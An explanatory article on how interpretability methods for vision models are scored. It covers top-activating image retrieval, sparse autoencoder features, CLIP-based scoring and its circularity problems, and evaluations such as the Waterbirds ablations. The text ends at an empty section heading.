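# Automated scoring of interpretability methods that retrieve a vision model component's top-activating images

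## What is retrieved, what is claimed and who judges

A vision model is a neural network that turns an image into an output such as a class label. Interpretability research tries to establish what the individual parts of such a model do. In one common method, called retrieval, a researcher runs a large collection of images through the model, records how strongly one part responds to each, and looks at the images with the strongest responses. If nearly all of them show bicycle wheels, the researcher concludes that the part detects bicycle wheels. Other methods start from a text or image query and use the part to retrieve matching images. Large models have thousands of parts, too many for people to inspect by eye, so researchers use other models to do much of the checking and report the resulting scores as evidence that an explanation is right.

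### What is retrieved

A component is the part of the model under study. It may be a neuron, a channel, an attention head (a unit that moves information between image positions), a whole block of layers or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (explained in a later paragraph). In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, a channel is the output of one filter, and much of the literature calls it a neuron. Transformers, the other main design, divide the image into patches and compute a list of numbers for each patch. In both designs a neuron has one value per image position, and these values form its activation map. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) studied two image encoders, one with 256 positions per image and the other with 4,096.

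Ranking images requires a single number for each image, so the researcher pools the map. Mean pooling averages the values $A_p(x)$ over all $P$ positions of image $x$, and max pooling keeps only the largest:

$$a_{\text{mean}}(x)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}A_p(x),\qquad a_{\text{max}}(x)=\max_p A_p(x).$$

The pooled number is the component's activation on that image. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced the MILAN labelling method, describes a neuron in a scene-classification network that activates on patches of grass near animals, but not on grass with no animals nearby. Suppose this neuron's map has four positions and the collection holds five images (both numbers are invented).

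| Image | Activation map | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dog at the edge of a lawn | 0, 1, 0, 9 | 2.5 | 9 |
| Flock of sheep in a meadow | 5, 6, 4, 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Cow in a field | 3, 4, 2, 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Empty lawn | 1, 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Kitchen | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five images are the probe set, and the *k* images with the highest activations are the top-activating images. For *k* = 2, mean pooling returns the sheep and the cow, while max pooling returns the dog and the sheep. Mean pooling favours properties that fill the frame, and max pooling favours a strong response in one spot. The choice of pooling can therefore change which images a judge sees. Mean pooling is the usual choice for vision models. Ferrando and colleagues use it, as does *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), a framework for evaluating descriptions of neurons.

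Real probe sets are much larger. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) used the top 20 images out of 50,000, or 0.04 percent. Kopf and colleagues point out that such images come from the extreme upper end of a neuron's responses and may not represent its overall behaviour. The images also depend on what the probe set contains. Every component has a top 20 in any probe set of at least 20 images, so the grass neuron would still produce a full row if the set contained only photographs of kitchens.

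Neurons are awkward objects to explain because many of them respond to unrelated things. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* includes one that activates on both dog faces and cupcakes. A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a response to this problem. It is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a vector $z$ of $d$ activations into a longer vector $f(z)$ in which only a few entries differ from zero, and its decoder rebuilds $z$ as a weighted sum of learned directions:

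$$f(z)=\text{TopK}(zW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat z=f(z)W_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

(TopK here keeps the largest entries for a single input and is unrelated to the top-activating images.) Each direction, a row of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is one SAE feature, and the matching entry of $f(z)$ is its activation. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a single concept, a property called monosemanticity. They first built SAEs for language models and later applied them to vision (*Beyond the Hard Budget*, 2026). The drawback is the number of components, which *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) puts at 2 to over 100 times the width of the original activation vector. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE turns 768 numbers per image patch into 8,192 features. That is 32 times the number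 of channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a standard subject of early neuron studies, which has 256.

### What is claimed

Papers often print a row of top-activating images with a description beneath it. Readers may take that pair as support for any of four claims:

1. Sharing: the images have something in common.
2. Naming: the description names what they have in common.
3. Prediction: the description tells how the component responds to any image, including images outside the row.
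4. Cause: the property in the description brings the response about.

A judge can test the sharing claim without a verbal description by comparing the images with one another and reporting how alike they are. The top-activating images should be more alike than random images from the same probe set, because any 15 photographs from the same source are likely to have something in common. Even then, high similarity doesn't show which shared feature the neuron responds to. The sheep and cow images, for example, share grass, livestock, daylight and open country.

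For the naming claim, the description has to fit the row of images better than other descriptions do, and the comparison is informative only when the alternatives are close. "Kitchen" is easy to rule out, but "grass", "grazing animals" and "countryside" all fit the sheep and the cow. Sometimes the images can't show which description is right, however carefully the judge looks. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found pairs of SAE features that activate on nearly identical images and regions but represent different properties, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. A description of either feature would fit both rows equally well.

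Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the prediction claim an exact form. They worked on language models, but the definition carries over. A description $E$ explains a neuron $a$ on a set of inputs $Q$ if, for every input $q$ in $Q$,

$$a(q)>0 \iff q\in[\![E]\!],$$

where $[\![E]\!]$ is the set of inputs that fit the description. A description can fail in two ways. In a Type I error the input fits the description and the neuron stays silent, as the grass neuron nearly does on the empty lawn if its description is just "grass". In a Type II error the neuron activates on an input that does not fit. Top-activating images can never expose a Type I error, since every one of them has a high activation by construction. They can expose a Type II error only if it happens near the top of the ranking. The prediction claim therefore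 needs other images: some that fit the description, whatever their activation, and some on which the component activates at levels below the top.

Huang and colleagues tested 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. They drew them from the 0.6 percent of neurons with the best scores under the original evaluation. The neurons activated on 64 percent of the inputs that fit their descriptions (a precision of 0.64), and the descriptions covered only half of the inputs on which the neurons activated (a recall of 0.50).

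A description may also predict well for the wrong reason. If every sheep in the probe set stands behind a wire fence, "sheep" will predict the response of a neuron that actually responds to wire. Testing whether the named property causes the response requires changing that property and leaving the rest of the image alone. *LINE* (2026), a method for describing neurons, uses a generative model to remove only the named object from a photograph and then measures how far the activation falls. If the edit also removes the fence, the fall doesn't show whether the neuron responds to sheep or to wire.

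Researchers can change the input to test what activates a component, or change the component and watch the model's output to test how it affects the rest of the model. These experiments are easy to confuse, but the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) distinguishes them. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) argues that changing the component cannot show whether a neuron encodes the concept in its description. For example, deleting a neuron may ruin the model's recognition of cows. This would show that the neuron matters for recognizing cows, but not whether it responds to hide, horns or pasture.

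*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (would changing A have changed B in this particular case?). Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Sharing, naming and prediction are all on the rung of association, however many images the evaluator uses, while the causal claim needs at least an intervention. The paper is about language models, and it lists automated descriptions among the methods whose users overreach, because they usually show that a description predicts when a feature activates and then conclude that the feature corresponds to the concept.

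The four claims are not strictly ordered by difficulty, however. For the neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, painting out the dogs should lower the activation, so the description "dog faces" would pass a causal test even though it misses every cupcake. Predictive and causal claims about a component therefore need separate evidence.

### Who judges

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), the first large automated method, scored channels against existing human labels, so nobody had to look at a neuron to produce a score. It merged five image collections into one called Broden, in which most labels mark the exact pixels that show an object, a part, a material or a colour. For each channel, the researchers kept the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent and compared them with the labelled regions for each of 1,197 concepts. The score was intersection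 over union (IoU), the area where the two overlap divided by the area that either covers, with both areas summed over the dataset. A channel counted as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeded the low threshold of 0.04. To test the names this produced, the researchers showed raters each channel's 15 top-activating images, with the active patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Among the channels people could interpret in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of human-written ones; in the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 percent. A channel that responds clearly to something missing from Broden still scores badly. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) also objects that only a small fraction of units in the best network exceeds even the 0.04 threshold,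 and that an overlap does not show what role the unit plays in the model's predictions.

MILAN dropped the fixed list of concepts in 2022. Annotators looked at the 15 top-activating images of each of about 20,000 units from seven vision models and described what the highlighted regions had in common, with three annotators per unit. Each of the 60,000 descriptions took about 30 seconds and cost eight cents. MILAN's captioning model learned from these descriptions to describe new neurons. For a set of top-activating regions $E$, it searches for the description $d$ that maximises $\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d)$, where the second term penalises phrases that people would write about any neuron. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* calls the results partial and potentially noisy, and MILAN sometimes described the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. Annotators also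 disagreed about what a row of images showed. This much human labour was feasible for a one-off dataset, but at the same rate the 8,192 features of a single SAE would take about 200 hours to annotate, which is a large part of why researchers turned to models as judges. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labelled all the neurons in five layers of a network in four minutes, without human annotation of neurons.

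The model that made this possible was CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for texts, and both produce vectors in the same space. The measure of closeness in that space is cosine similarity:

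$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of two vectors, not their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, which stays the same if (3, 4) is replaced with (6, 8).

Training consists of a matching task. From a batch of $N$ pairs, CLIP computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image $i$ with every text $j$. The loss for image $i$ is

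$$-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},$$

which is small when the image is much closer to its own text than to the others. A matching term does the same for each text across the images, and training averages the two. With the batch size that Radford and colleagues used, 32,768, there are about 1.07 billion possible pairings, of which 32,768 are real. The number $\tau$, the temperature, is learned along with the rest and sets how much small differences count. Its developers capped $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, a text whose cosine is 0.01 higher than another's is favoured by about 2.7 to 1, and one whose cosine is 0.1 higher by about 22,000 to 1.

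CLIP is trained to score an image's matching text higher than the other texts in the batch. A cosine of 0.3 therefore has no fixed meaning like "30 percent correct", and evaluators who use CLIP as a judge learn something from a score mainly by comparing it with the scores of alternatives. Evaluators also use CLIP's vectors to compare images with each other. The training loss never compares two images directly, so this ability is a by-product of learning to match images with texts.

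Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, are the other main kind of automated judge. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, a VLM receives a grid of a neuron's top 20 images, with heatmaps showing where the neuron was active, and judges whether the neuron responds to one visual feature or to several unrelated ones. Unlike CLIP, which compares two items at a time and returns a number, a VLM can process all the images together and answer a question about them.

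## Scoring retrieval by a text query or a reference image

A researcher can check whether a component represents a property such as location by using it to retrieve images for the query "forest" and seeing whether they show forests. A neuron's activation is a single number that ranks the images, but an attention head outputs a vector, so the researcher has to pick a direction to measure it along. A text query can supply that direction if its vector lies in the same space as the head's vectors.

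### Splitting CLIP's image vector into contributions

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, showed that CLIP's own heads meet this condition. They studied the versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer, which builds its output by addition. Each layer contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every position separately. Heads and MLPs all add vectors to a running total, and a final linear step turns the total into the image vector $z$. Apart from a normalisation step, which the paper handles separately, this gives

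$$z=c_0+\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the contribution of component $i$ (one head or one MLP) and $c_0$ is whatever remains. Every $c_i$ lies in the space that CLIP's images and texts share. For a text with vector $y$,

$$z\cdot y=c_0\cdot y+\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\cdot y,$$

so each component supplies a share of the match between the image and the text. These are direct contributions only. If a head affects the image vector by influencing a later head, the sum credits the later one.

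To find out which terms matter, the researchers used mean ablation, which replaces a term with its average over many images. Mean-ablating all the MLPs in a large CLIP model lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 75.25 to 74.12 percent. Among the attention layers, only the last four had a large direct effect.

An algorithm called TextSpan then labelled the heads in those four layers. From a pool of 3,498 sentences, it picks the one whose direction accounts for the most variation in a head's output, removes that direction and repeats. For one head, the top sentences included "A charcoal gray color" and "Image with a red color". For another, they all concerned numbers, such as "Image with six subjects" and "The number fifteen". Some heads had no clear theme. The model still reached 72.77 percent on ImageNet when each head's output was reduced to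 the directions of 60 sentences and everything outside the four layers was replaced by its mean.

Gandelsman and colleagues also retrieved the images with the highest $c_i\cdot y$ for a head's top sentence. Judging by eye, they reported that the images matched the text.

### Extending the method to other models

Most vision models have no text encoder, so their components' contributions are not in a space shared with text. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extended the approach to five such models: DeiT, Swin and MaxViT, which were trained to classify ImageNet images, and DINO and DINOv2, which were trained on images without labels.

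The procedure begins with the same kind of sum. These models differ in how their attention works and how they combine positions, so anyone deriving the sum by hand would have to do it separately for each model. A program called RepDecompose derives it automatically. It starts from the final representation and works backwards through the record of the computation, splitting each linear operation into a sum until it reaches a nonlinear one. Treating each head and MLP as a component and grouping the early layers into $c_0$ gives 65 components for DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, 134 for Swin and 156 for MaxViT.

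Next, each component gets its own linear map $f_i$ into CLIP's space. Training adjusts the maps to minimise

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\,z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_i\lVert f_i^{\top}f_i-I\rVert_F .$$

The first term is small when the mapped contributions add up to a vector that points the same way as CLIP's vector for the same image. The second term keeps each map close to a rotation, which leaves lengths unchanged. Without it, a map could take a component with a strong shape signal and a weak texture signal and amplify the texture signal until it became the stronger of the two. The paper proves that only rotations and reflections, all scaled by one common constant, rule out such reversals within and between components. Training uses the ImageNet validation images and needs no labels.

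DeiT can be used to check the maps because its final layer already holds one vector for each ImageNet class. The researchers ran TextSpan on DeiT's components with these vectors to get ten class names per component, then ran it again on the mapped components with CLIP's vectors for the names of all the ImageNet classes. On average, 18.5 percent of the names matched exactly, compared with 15.5 percent without the rotation penalty and 8 percent with a single map for all components. Two random lists of ten from 1,000 classes would share 1 percent of their names on average, so the maps preserve a good deal of information about the components. Still, more than eight in ten names changed, though some of the replacements were close to the originals.

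The researchers then scored every component for properties such as colour, pattern and location. (The paper calls these "features", but they have nothing to do with SAE features.) A short list of text queries stands for each property. For location the list is "sea", "beach", "forest", "desert", "city", "sky" and "marsh", and the paper calls the choice arbitrary. The method turns the query vectors into perpendicular directions $b_1,\dots,b_m$ and computes

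$$s_{i,p}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\operatorname{corr}_x\Big(f_i(c_i(x))\cdot b_j,\ \sum_{k}f_k(c_k(x))\cdot b_j\Big),$$

where the correlation runs over images $x$. A component scores high for location if its value along these directions rises and falls with that of the whole mapped representation.

To retrieve images, the researcher sums the mapped contributions of the highest-scoring components for each ImageNet validation image, then ranks the images by the cosine similarity between that sum and CLIP's vector for "forest" or "beach". Balasubramanian and colleagues show the top three images for successive groups of three DeiT components, ordered by location score. The images become less relevant as the score falls. Because many of the groups retrieved relevant images, Balasubramanian and colleagues prefer a continuous score to a single label per component.

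### Agreement with CLIP's ranking

A few rows of pictures cannot show that the scoring function works in general, so the researchers compared it with a second score based on retrieval. For component $i$ and a query $t$ with text vector $y_t$, they computed the component's cosine similarity to the query on every image. They computed the same quantity for CLIP's own image vector, correlated the two lists and averaged over the set $T_p$ of queries for the property:

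$$g_{i,p}=\frac{1}{|T_p|}\sum_{t\in T_p}\operatorname{corr}_x\Big(\cos\big(f_i(c_i(x)),y_t\big),\ \cos\big(z_{\text{CLIP}}(x),y_t\big)\Big).$$

The paper uses the score $g$ as a proxy for the ground truth. This score is high when a component ranks images for "forest", "beach" and the other queries in much the same order as CLIP does.

The last step compares the orderings that $s$ and $g$ produce, using Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ items without ties, where $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks, this is

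$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones. The researchers compared the two orderings of the components for each property, then averaged over properties. They also compared the two orderings of the properties for each component, then averaged over components.

| Model | Ordering of properties (averaged over components) | Ordering of components (averaged over properties) |
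|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 0.531 | 0.684 |
| DINO | 0.714 | 0.723 |
| DINOv2 | 0.716 | 0.703 |
| Swin | 0.628 | 0.801 |
| MaxViT | 0.681 | 0.849 |

The right-hand column averages the correlations for seven properties, which vary considerably. For DeiT they range from 0.563 for texture to 0.818 for location, and for DINOv2 from 0.510 for shape to 0.875 for animals. Location has the highest correlation in three of the five models and the second highest in the other two. "Forest" and "beach" are both locations, so they show the method close to its best.

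A small example with invented numbers shows what the calculation measures. Suppose "forest" is the only query for location, there are five images and three components, and the cosine similarities to the query are as follows.

| Image | CLIP | Component A | Component B | Component C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine forest | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Woodland path | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Office door with a sign reading "Forest" | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
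| Beach | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Kitchen | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| **Correlation with CLIP** | | **1.00** | **0.49** | **−0.04** |

The order by $g$ is A, B, C. If the scoring function $s$ also gives A, B, C, the Spearman correlation is 1.

But CLIP wrongly ranks the office door above the woodland path. It is prone to this error because it responds to written words in images. Component A makes the same error and gets a nearly perfect score, while component B ranks the two real forests first and the door last and gets less than half of A's score. If CLIP had given the door 0.18 instead of 0.28, the correlations would be 0.71 for A, 0.94 for B and 0.14 for C. The reference order would then be B, A, C, and the Spearman correlation would drop to 1 − 12/24 = 0.5, although no component had changed.

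In a set of thousands of images, a single error of this kind hardly matters, and scattered errors lower every component's correlation somewhat. Systematic errors, which CLIP repeats across many images, are more damaging when some components share them, because a score based on agreement with CLIP favours those components.

The example also shows that Spearman correlation measures only how similarly two scores order the components. If all three correlations with CLIP were a tenth as large, the Spearman correlation would still be 1. The value of 0.849 for MaxViT means that $s$ and $g$ rank its components similarly, but it doesn't measure how many forest images any of them would retrieve.

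### Retrieval by a reference image

A researcher can also start from a picture and ask for others that resemble it in one respect. Here it isn't enough for a component to score high on the chosen property, because it may score equally high on others. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore choose the components with the largest margin

$$\min_{p'\neq p}\,(s_{i,p}-s_{i,p'}).$$

To take invented scores, a component with 0.8 for pattern and 0.7 for fabric has a margin of at most 0.1. One with 0.6 for pattern and no more than 0.2 for anything else has a margin of at least 0.4, so it is the better choice for pattern. The researchers add up the original, unmapped contributions of the chosen set $C$,

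$$z_p(x)=\sum_{i\in C}c_i(x),$$

and rank images by the cosine similarity between their $z_p$ and that of the reference image.

For a handbag with a leopard print, the pattern components retrieved leopards, while the fabric components retrieved other bags in a similar glossy material. The researchers judged these results by eye and tuned the number of components separately for each reference image, settling on about three for the smaller models and nine for Swin and MaxViT. With too few components, the results did not resemble the reference image, and with too many, they resembled it in every respect. Because the researchers adjusted the number while looking at the results, the examples show that suitable settings exist for some images, but not how often a setting fixed in advance would work.

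Other papers on CLIP's heads also show example retrievals without scoring them. Gandelsman and colleagues ranked images by the inner product of one head's contributions and showed the four nearest neighbours. Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, combined all the heads with the same label. In their example, the "colors" heads are used to retrieve four images that share the orange, black and green of a tiger picture. The paper's numerical scores are for the heads' text labels, not the retrieved images.

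An evaluator can score retrieval automatically if the images are labelled for the property in question. The evaluator splits the labelled images into queries and a database, ranks the database for each query, and counts an image as relevant if it has the same label as the query. The usual measure is average precision. To compute it, the evaluator takes the fraction of images that are relevant up to and including each relevant image in the ranking, then averages these fractions. For example, if the query is for a red object and the only two red objects in a database of five images are at ranks 1 and 4, average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. The mean over all queries is the mean average precision.

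*CLAY* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure, with one tenth of each dataset as queries. One dataset, Clevr4, has labels for the shape, colour, texture and count of simple computer-generated objects. Ordinary CLIP similarity scored 61.7 percent for shape but only 19.9 for colour, 18.1 for texture and 13.9 for count. CLAY compares the same CLIP vectors only along directions derived from texts about the chosen property, which raised the colour score to 67.9. So CLIP's vectors contain colour information, but colour has little influence on their overall similarity. Replacing human judgment with plain CLIP similarity between images would therefore mean marking a head that retrieves red things of every shape as a failure.

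Similar tests include deliberate distractors. *FocalLens* (2025) describes an example from the GeneCIS benchmark in which the query is a white laptop with the condition "color" and the images to search include a black laptop. A method that matches only the object can pick the wrong image. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) also uses GeneCIS, and it reports mean average precision on a separate test of retrieval by attribute.

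All three works test whole image representations, but their procedures would work equally well on a set of components. The evaluator would fix the number of components beforehand and rank the database by $z_p$. The natural baselines are the model's full representation, random sets of the same size, and the components that the scoring function selected for other properties. If the "colour" components specialise in colour, they should beat these baselines on the colour labels but not on the shape labels.

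### The circularity objection

The evaluation by text query has a more basic problem than occasional errors by CLIP. CLIP has a part in almost every step:

1. Training fits the maps so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's image vector.
2. It does so on the ImageNet validation images, the same images that the components later retrieve.
3. CLIP's text encoder supplies the query vectors.
4. CLIP's similarities to those same query vectors supply the reference ranking.

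The fitting therefore produces part of the agreement between a mapped component and CLIP, so that agreement isn't independent evidence that the component responds to forests.

The objection applies even more strongly to the Spearman figures. The scoring function $s$ correlates a component with the whole mapped representation, and the reference $g$ correlates it with CLIP's image vector. Training makes these two vectors similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.83 for DeiT. If the fit were perfect, $s$ and $g$ would differ only in technical details, such as the step that makes the query directions perpendicular, and they would agree closely even if CLIP misidentified every forest. Much of the agreement in the table may therefore reflect only how well the mapping fits CLIP.

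The objection has limits, because the loss applies to the sum and has no term for how well an individual component matches CLIP on any query. The rotation penalty also restricts each map. No linear map can extract information that a component's output lacks, so if a component ranks forests first among images not used in the fitting, its output must carry information about forests or about something that usually accompanies them.

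Whether the model relies on that information is a separate question. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2026) criticises methods that align a classifier's features with CLIP for describing what is visible in an image rather than what drives the prediction. Its example is Text-To-Concept, an earlier method that outputs "cushions" for an image the classifier has labelled "cat". Text-To-Concept translates the whole representation at once. Separate maps for each component are more specific, but they are also fitted to CLIP's representation of the entire image.

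Balasubramanian and colleagues reply that retrieval by a reference image computes similarity in the model's own space and uses CLIP only to select the components. They conclude that the components' specialisation does not come from the alignment with CLIP. The handbag example supports this, since only the contributions themselves favour leopards over bags in the ranking step. But the evidence is a set of selected examples with hand-tuned settings. A labelled test of the kind described above would make the reply much stronger.

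Better evidence comes from an experiment with Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Models tend to use the background as a clue and misclassify birds in the wrong setting. The researchers selected the ten components most associated with location but not with birds, replaced their contributions with the mean, and measured accuracy again. The dataset's labels, rather than CLIP, determine which answers count as correct. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the change.

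| Model | Water bird on water | Water bird on land | Land bird on water | Land bird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 98.5 → 97.1 | 73.3 → 81.5 | 78.7 → 88.6 | 99.1 → 98.0 |
| CLIP | 92.0 → 81.4 | 50.7 → 74.6 | 53.4 → 74.4 | 94.8 → 85.7 |
| DINO | 98.5 → 94.4 | 80.0 → 91.1 | 83.2 → 94.3 | 98.2 → 95.6 |
| DINOv2 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 96.7 → 98.1 | 97.1 → 97.8 | 100.0 → 99.7 |
| Swin | 98.9 → 98.9 | 83.4 → 87.1 | 89.3 → 92.3 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
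| MaxViT | 95.9 → 94.2 | 79.6 → 81.4 | 77.7 → 83.2 | 97.0 → 96.1 |

Accuracy on the worst of the four groups rose in all six models. Accuracy on birds in the wrong setting rose in every model, while accuracy on birds in their usual setting fell or stayed the same, with losses of 9 to 11 points in CLIP and about 4 at most in the other models. One would expect these changes if the ablation removed information about the background, which misleads the models when a bird is in the wrong setting and helps them when it is in its usual one.

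These results compare each model only with its unaltered version, and removing arbitrary components might also help. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this in an earlier version of the experiment, where they picked out the location heads by hand from the TextSpan descriptions. In their large CLIP model, removing those heads raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7 to 72.9 percent, while removing ten random heads raised it to 57.7 percent in the best of five attempts. In a smaller model, accuracy rose from 45.6 percent to 57.5 percent with the targeted removal and to 52.3 percent with the best random one. Random removal can therefore produce a substantial part of such a gain, though not all of it in these models.

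The Waterbirds result is non-circular evidence that the selected components carry information about the background that affects the model's classifications. It doesn't validate the ranking for any particular query, because components that only separate water from land would pass this test and could still be useless for telling a forest from a desert.

### Scoring heads against labelled images

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 that studies heads and neurons through the images they favour does not measure success at retrieval. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) collected the ten images to which each neuron, or neuron-attention-head pair, contributed most and measured how tightly the images' vectors cluster, which requires no query. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) had three language models judge whether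 a CLIP head's five TextSpan descriptions fit its label, without seeing any images. *DeAR* (2026) also starts from TextSpan descriptions and computes how specialised each head is.

*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) scores each of the 144 attention heads in a CLIP image encoder by how much removing that head alone changes the whole model's recall, the share of correct matches that the model finds. Removing a single harmful head raised mean recall by up to 1.2 percent. The change in recall shows whether a head helps or hurts retrieval, but not what the head responds to.

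In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) scored individual attention heads as image retrievers in four VLMs that accept several images in one prompt. In their main test, the prompt contains ten images and a question such as whether there is a bottle in the image that contains a sofa. To answer, the model has to find the image with the sofa. For each head, the researchers summed the attention from the word "sofa" to each image and checked whether the correct image received the most. They had chosen the head beforehand on a different dataset, so the test did not reward a lucky selection.

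| Retriever | Right image ranked first |
|---|---|
| One attention head (range over four VLMs) | 78.7–83.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 75.1% |
| SigLIP | 64.9% |
| CLIP | 57.3% |
| Chance | 10% |

Park and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven. The head draws on the whole prompt and on details of each image, while CLIP compares one vector per image with an isolated text. Still, all the retrievers faced the same cases, so in at least 21.4 percent of cases (78.7 minus 57.3), even the weakest of the four heads must have been right where CLIP was wrong. An evaluator who used CLIP's first choice as the reference would count all of those correct retrievals as errors.

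Attention shows which inputs a head draws on but not what information it passes on, so the researchers also trained a small retriever for each head to identify the right image from the head's output alone. For the best heads, the retriever picked the right image 47 to 60 percent of the time from a pool of 1,200 images not used in training. Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 heads by this measure were also in the top 100 by attention.

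To see which heads the models depend on, Park and colleagues set the outputs of up to 30 heads to zero and measured how accurately the models answered the questions. Removing heads that ranked high on both measures lowered accuracy most consistently. Removing heads that ranked high only with the trained retriever had little more effect than removing random heads. A map fitted to a component's output, whether by this method or by alignment with CLIP, can therefore recover information that the model barely relies on.

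## Scoring how well a description fits the retrieved images

Researchers often have no query to start from. They collect a component's top-activating images, a person or a model writes a description of them, and a judge tests the naming claim by rating how well the description fits the images.

### The CLIP score

CLIP can judge the fit directly, because its text and image vectors lie in the same space. For a description $d$ and top-activating images $x_1,\dots,x_k$, the CLIP score is the average cosine similarity

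$$\text{CLIP score}(d)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(T(d),\,I(x_i)\big),$$

where $T$ and $I$ are CLIP's text and image encoders. The table gives invented similarities for three images and two descriptions.

| Image | "Grazing animals" | "Countryside" |
|---|---|---|
| Flock of sheep in a meadow | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Cow in a field | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Horses by a fence | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| **CLIP score** | **0.27** | **0.25** |

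Judging whether 0.27 is a good score requires a baseline. Suppose unrelated descriptions, such as "kitchen" and "bicycle wheel", average 0.18 on the same three images. "Grazing animals" then scores 0.09 above the baseline and "countryside" 0.07 above it, so both fit, almost equally well.

Now suppose the researcher keeps the two descriptions but scores them on random images from the probe set. "Grazing animals" averages 0.17 and "countryside" 0.22, because many of the photographs show the outdoors. The margins over these averages are 0.10 and 0.03, so "countryside" fits the three retrieved images only slightly better than it fits photographs in general. This comparison corrects for descriptions that score high with any image, while the comparison with mismatched descriptions corrects for images that score high with any text.

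In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used random images as a baseline. They trained an SAE on the VLM LLaVA-NeXT-8B, had a larger VLM describe the features from their top five images, and scored 5,000 of the features. The average CLIP score was 0.236, compared with 0.182 for five random images, so descriptions scored only about 0.05 higher on the images they were written for. The baseline also varied with the kind of description. Scene descriptions scored 0.244 on the top-activating images and 0.181 on random ones, while colour descriptions scored 0.203 and 0.196, partly because colour words fit random images better than other descriptions do.

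Scores from different papers are not comparable. Ferrando and colleagues tested three ways of writing descriptions for SAE features in the image encoder of the VLM Gemma 3, and got CLIP scores between 0.186 and 0.193. Scores that low would be close to chance in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but Ferrando and colleagues hid parts of the images before scoring them, and their controls, which included random directions in place of real features, scored substantially lower. Their best method's lead of 0.003 over the next was statistically significant, but with thousands of features even a tiny difference can be. A small lead may also be a poor measure of quality, since Gu and colleagues found that CLIP scores stayed flat while descriptions improved on another test.

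### Which images, and how much of each

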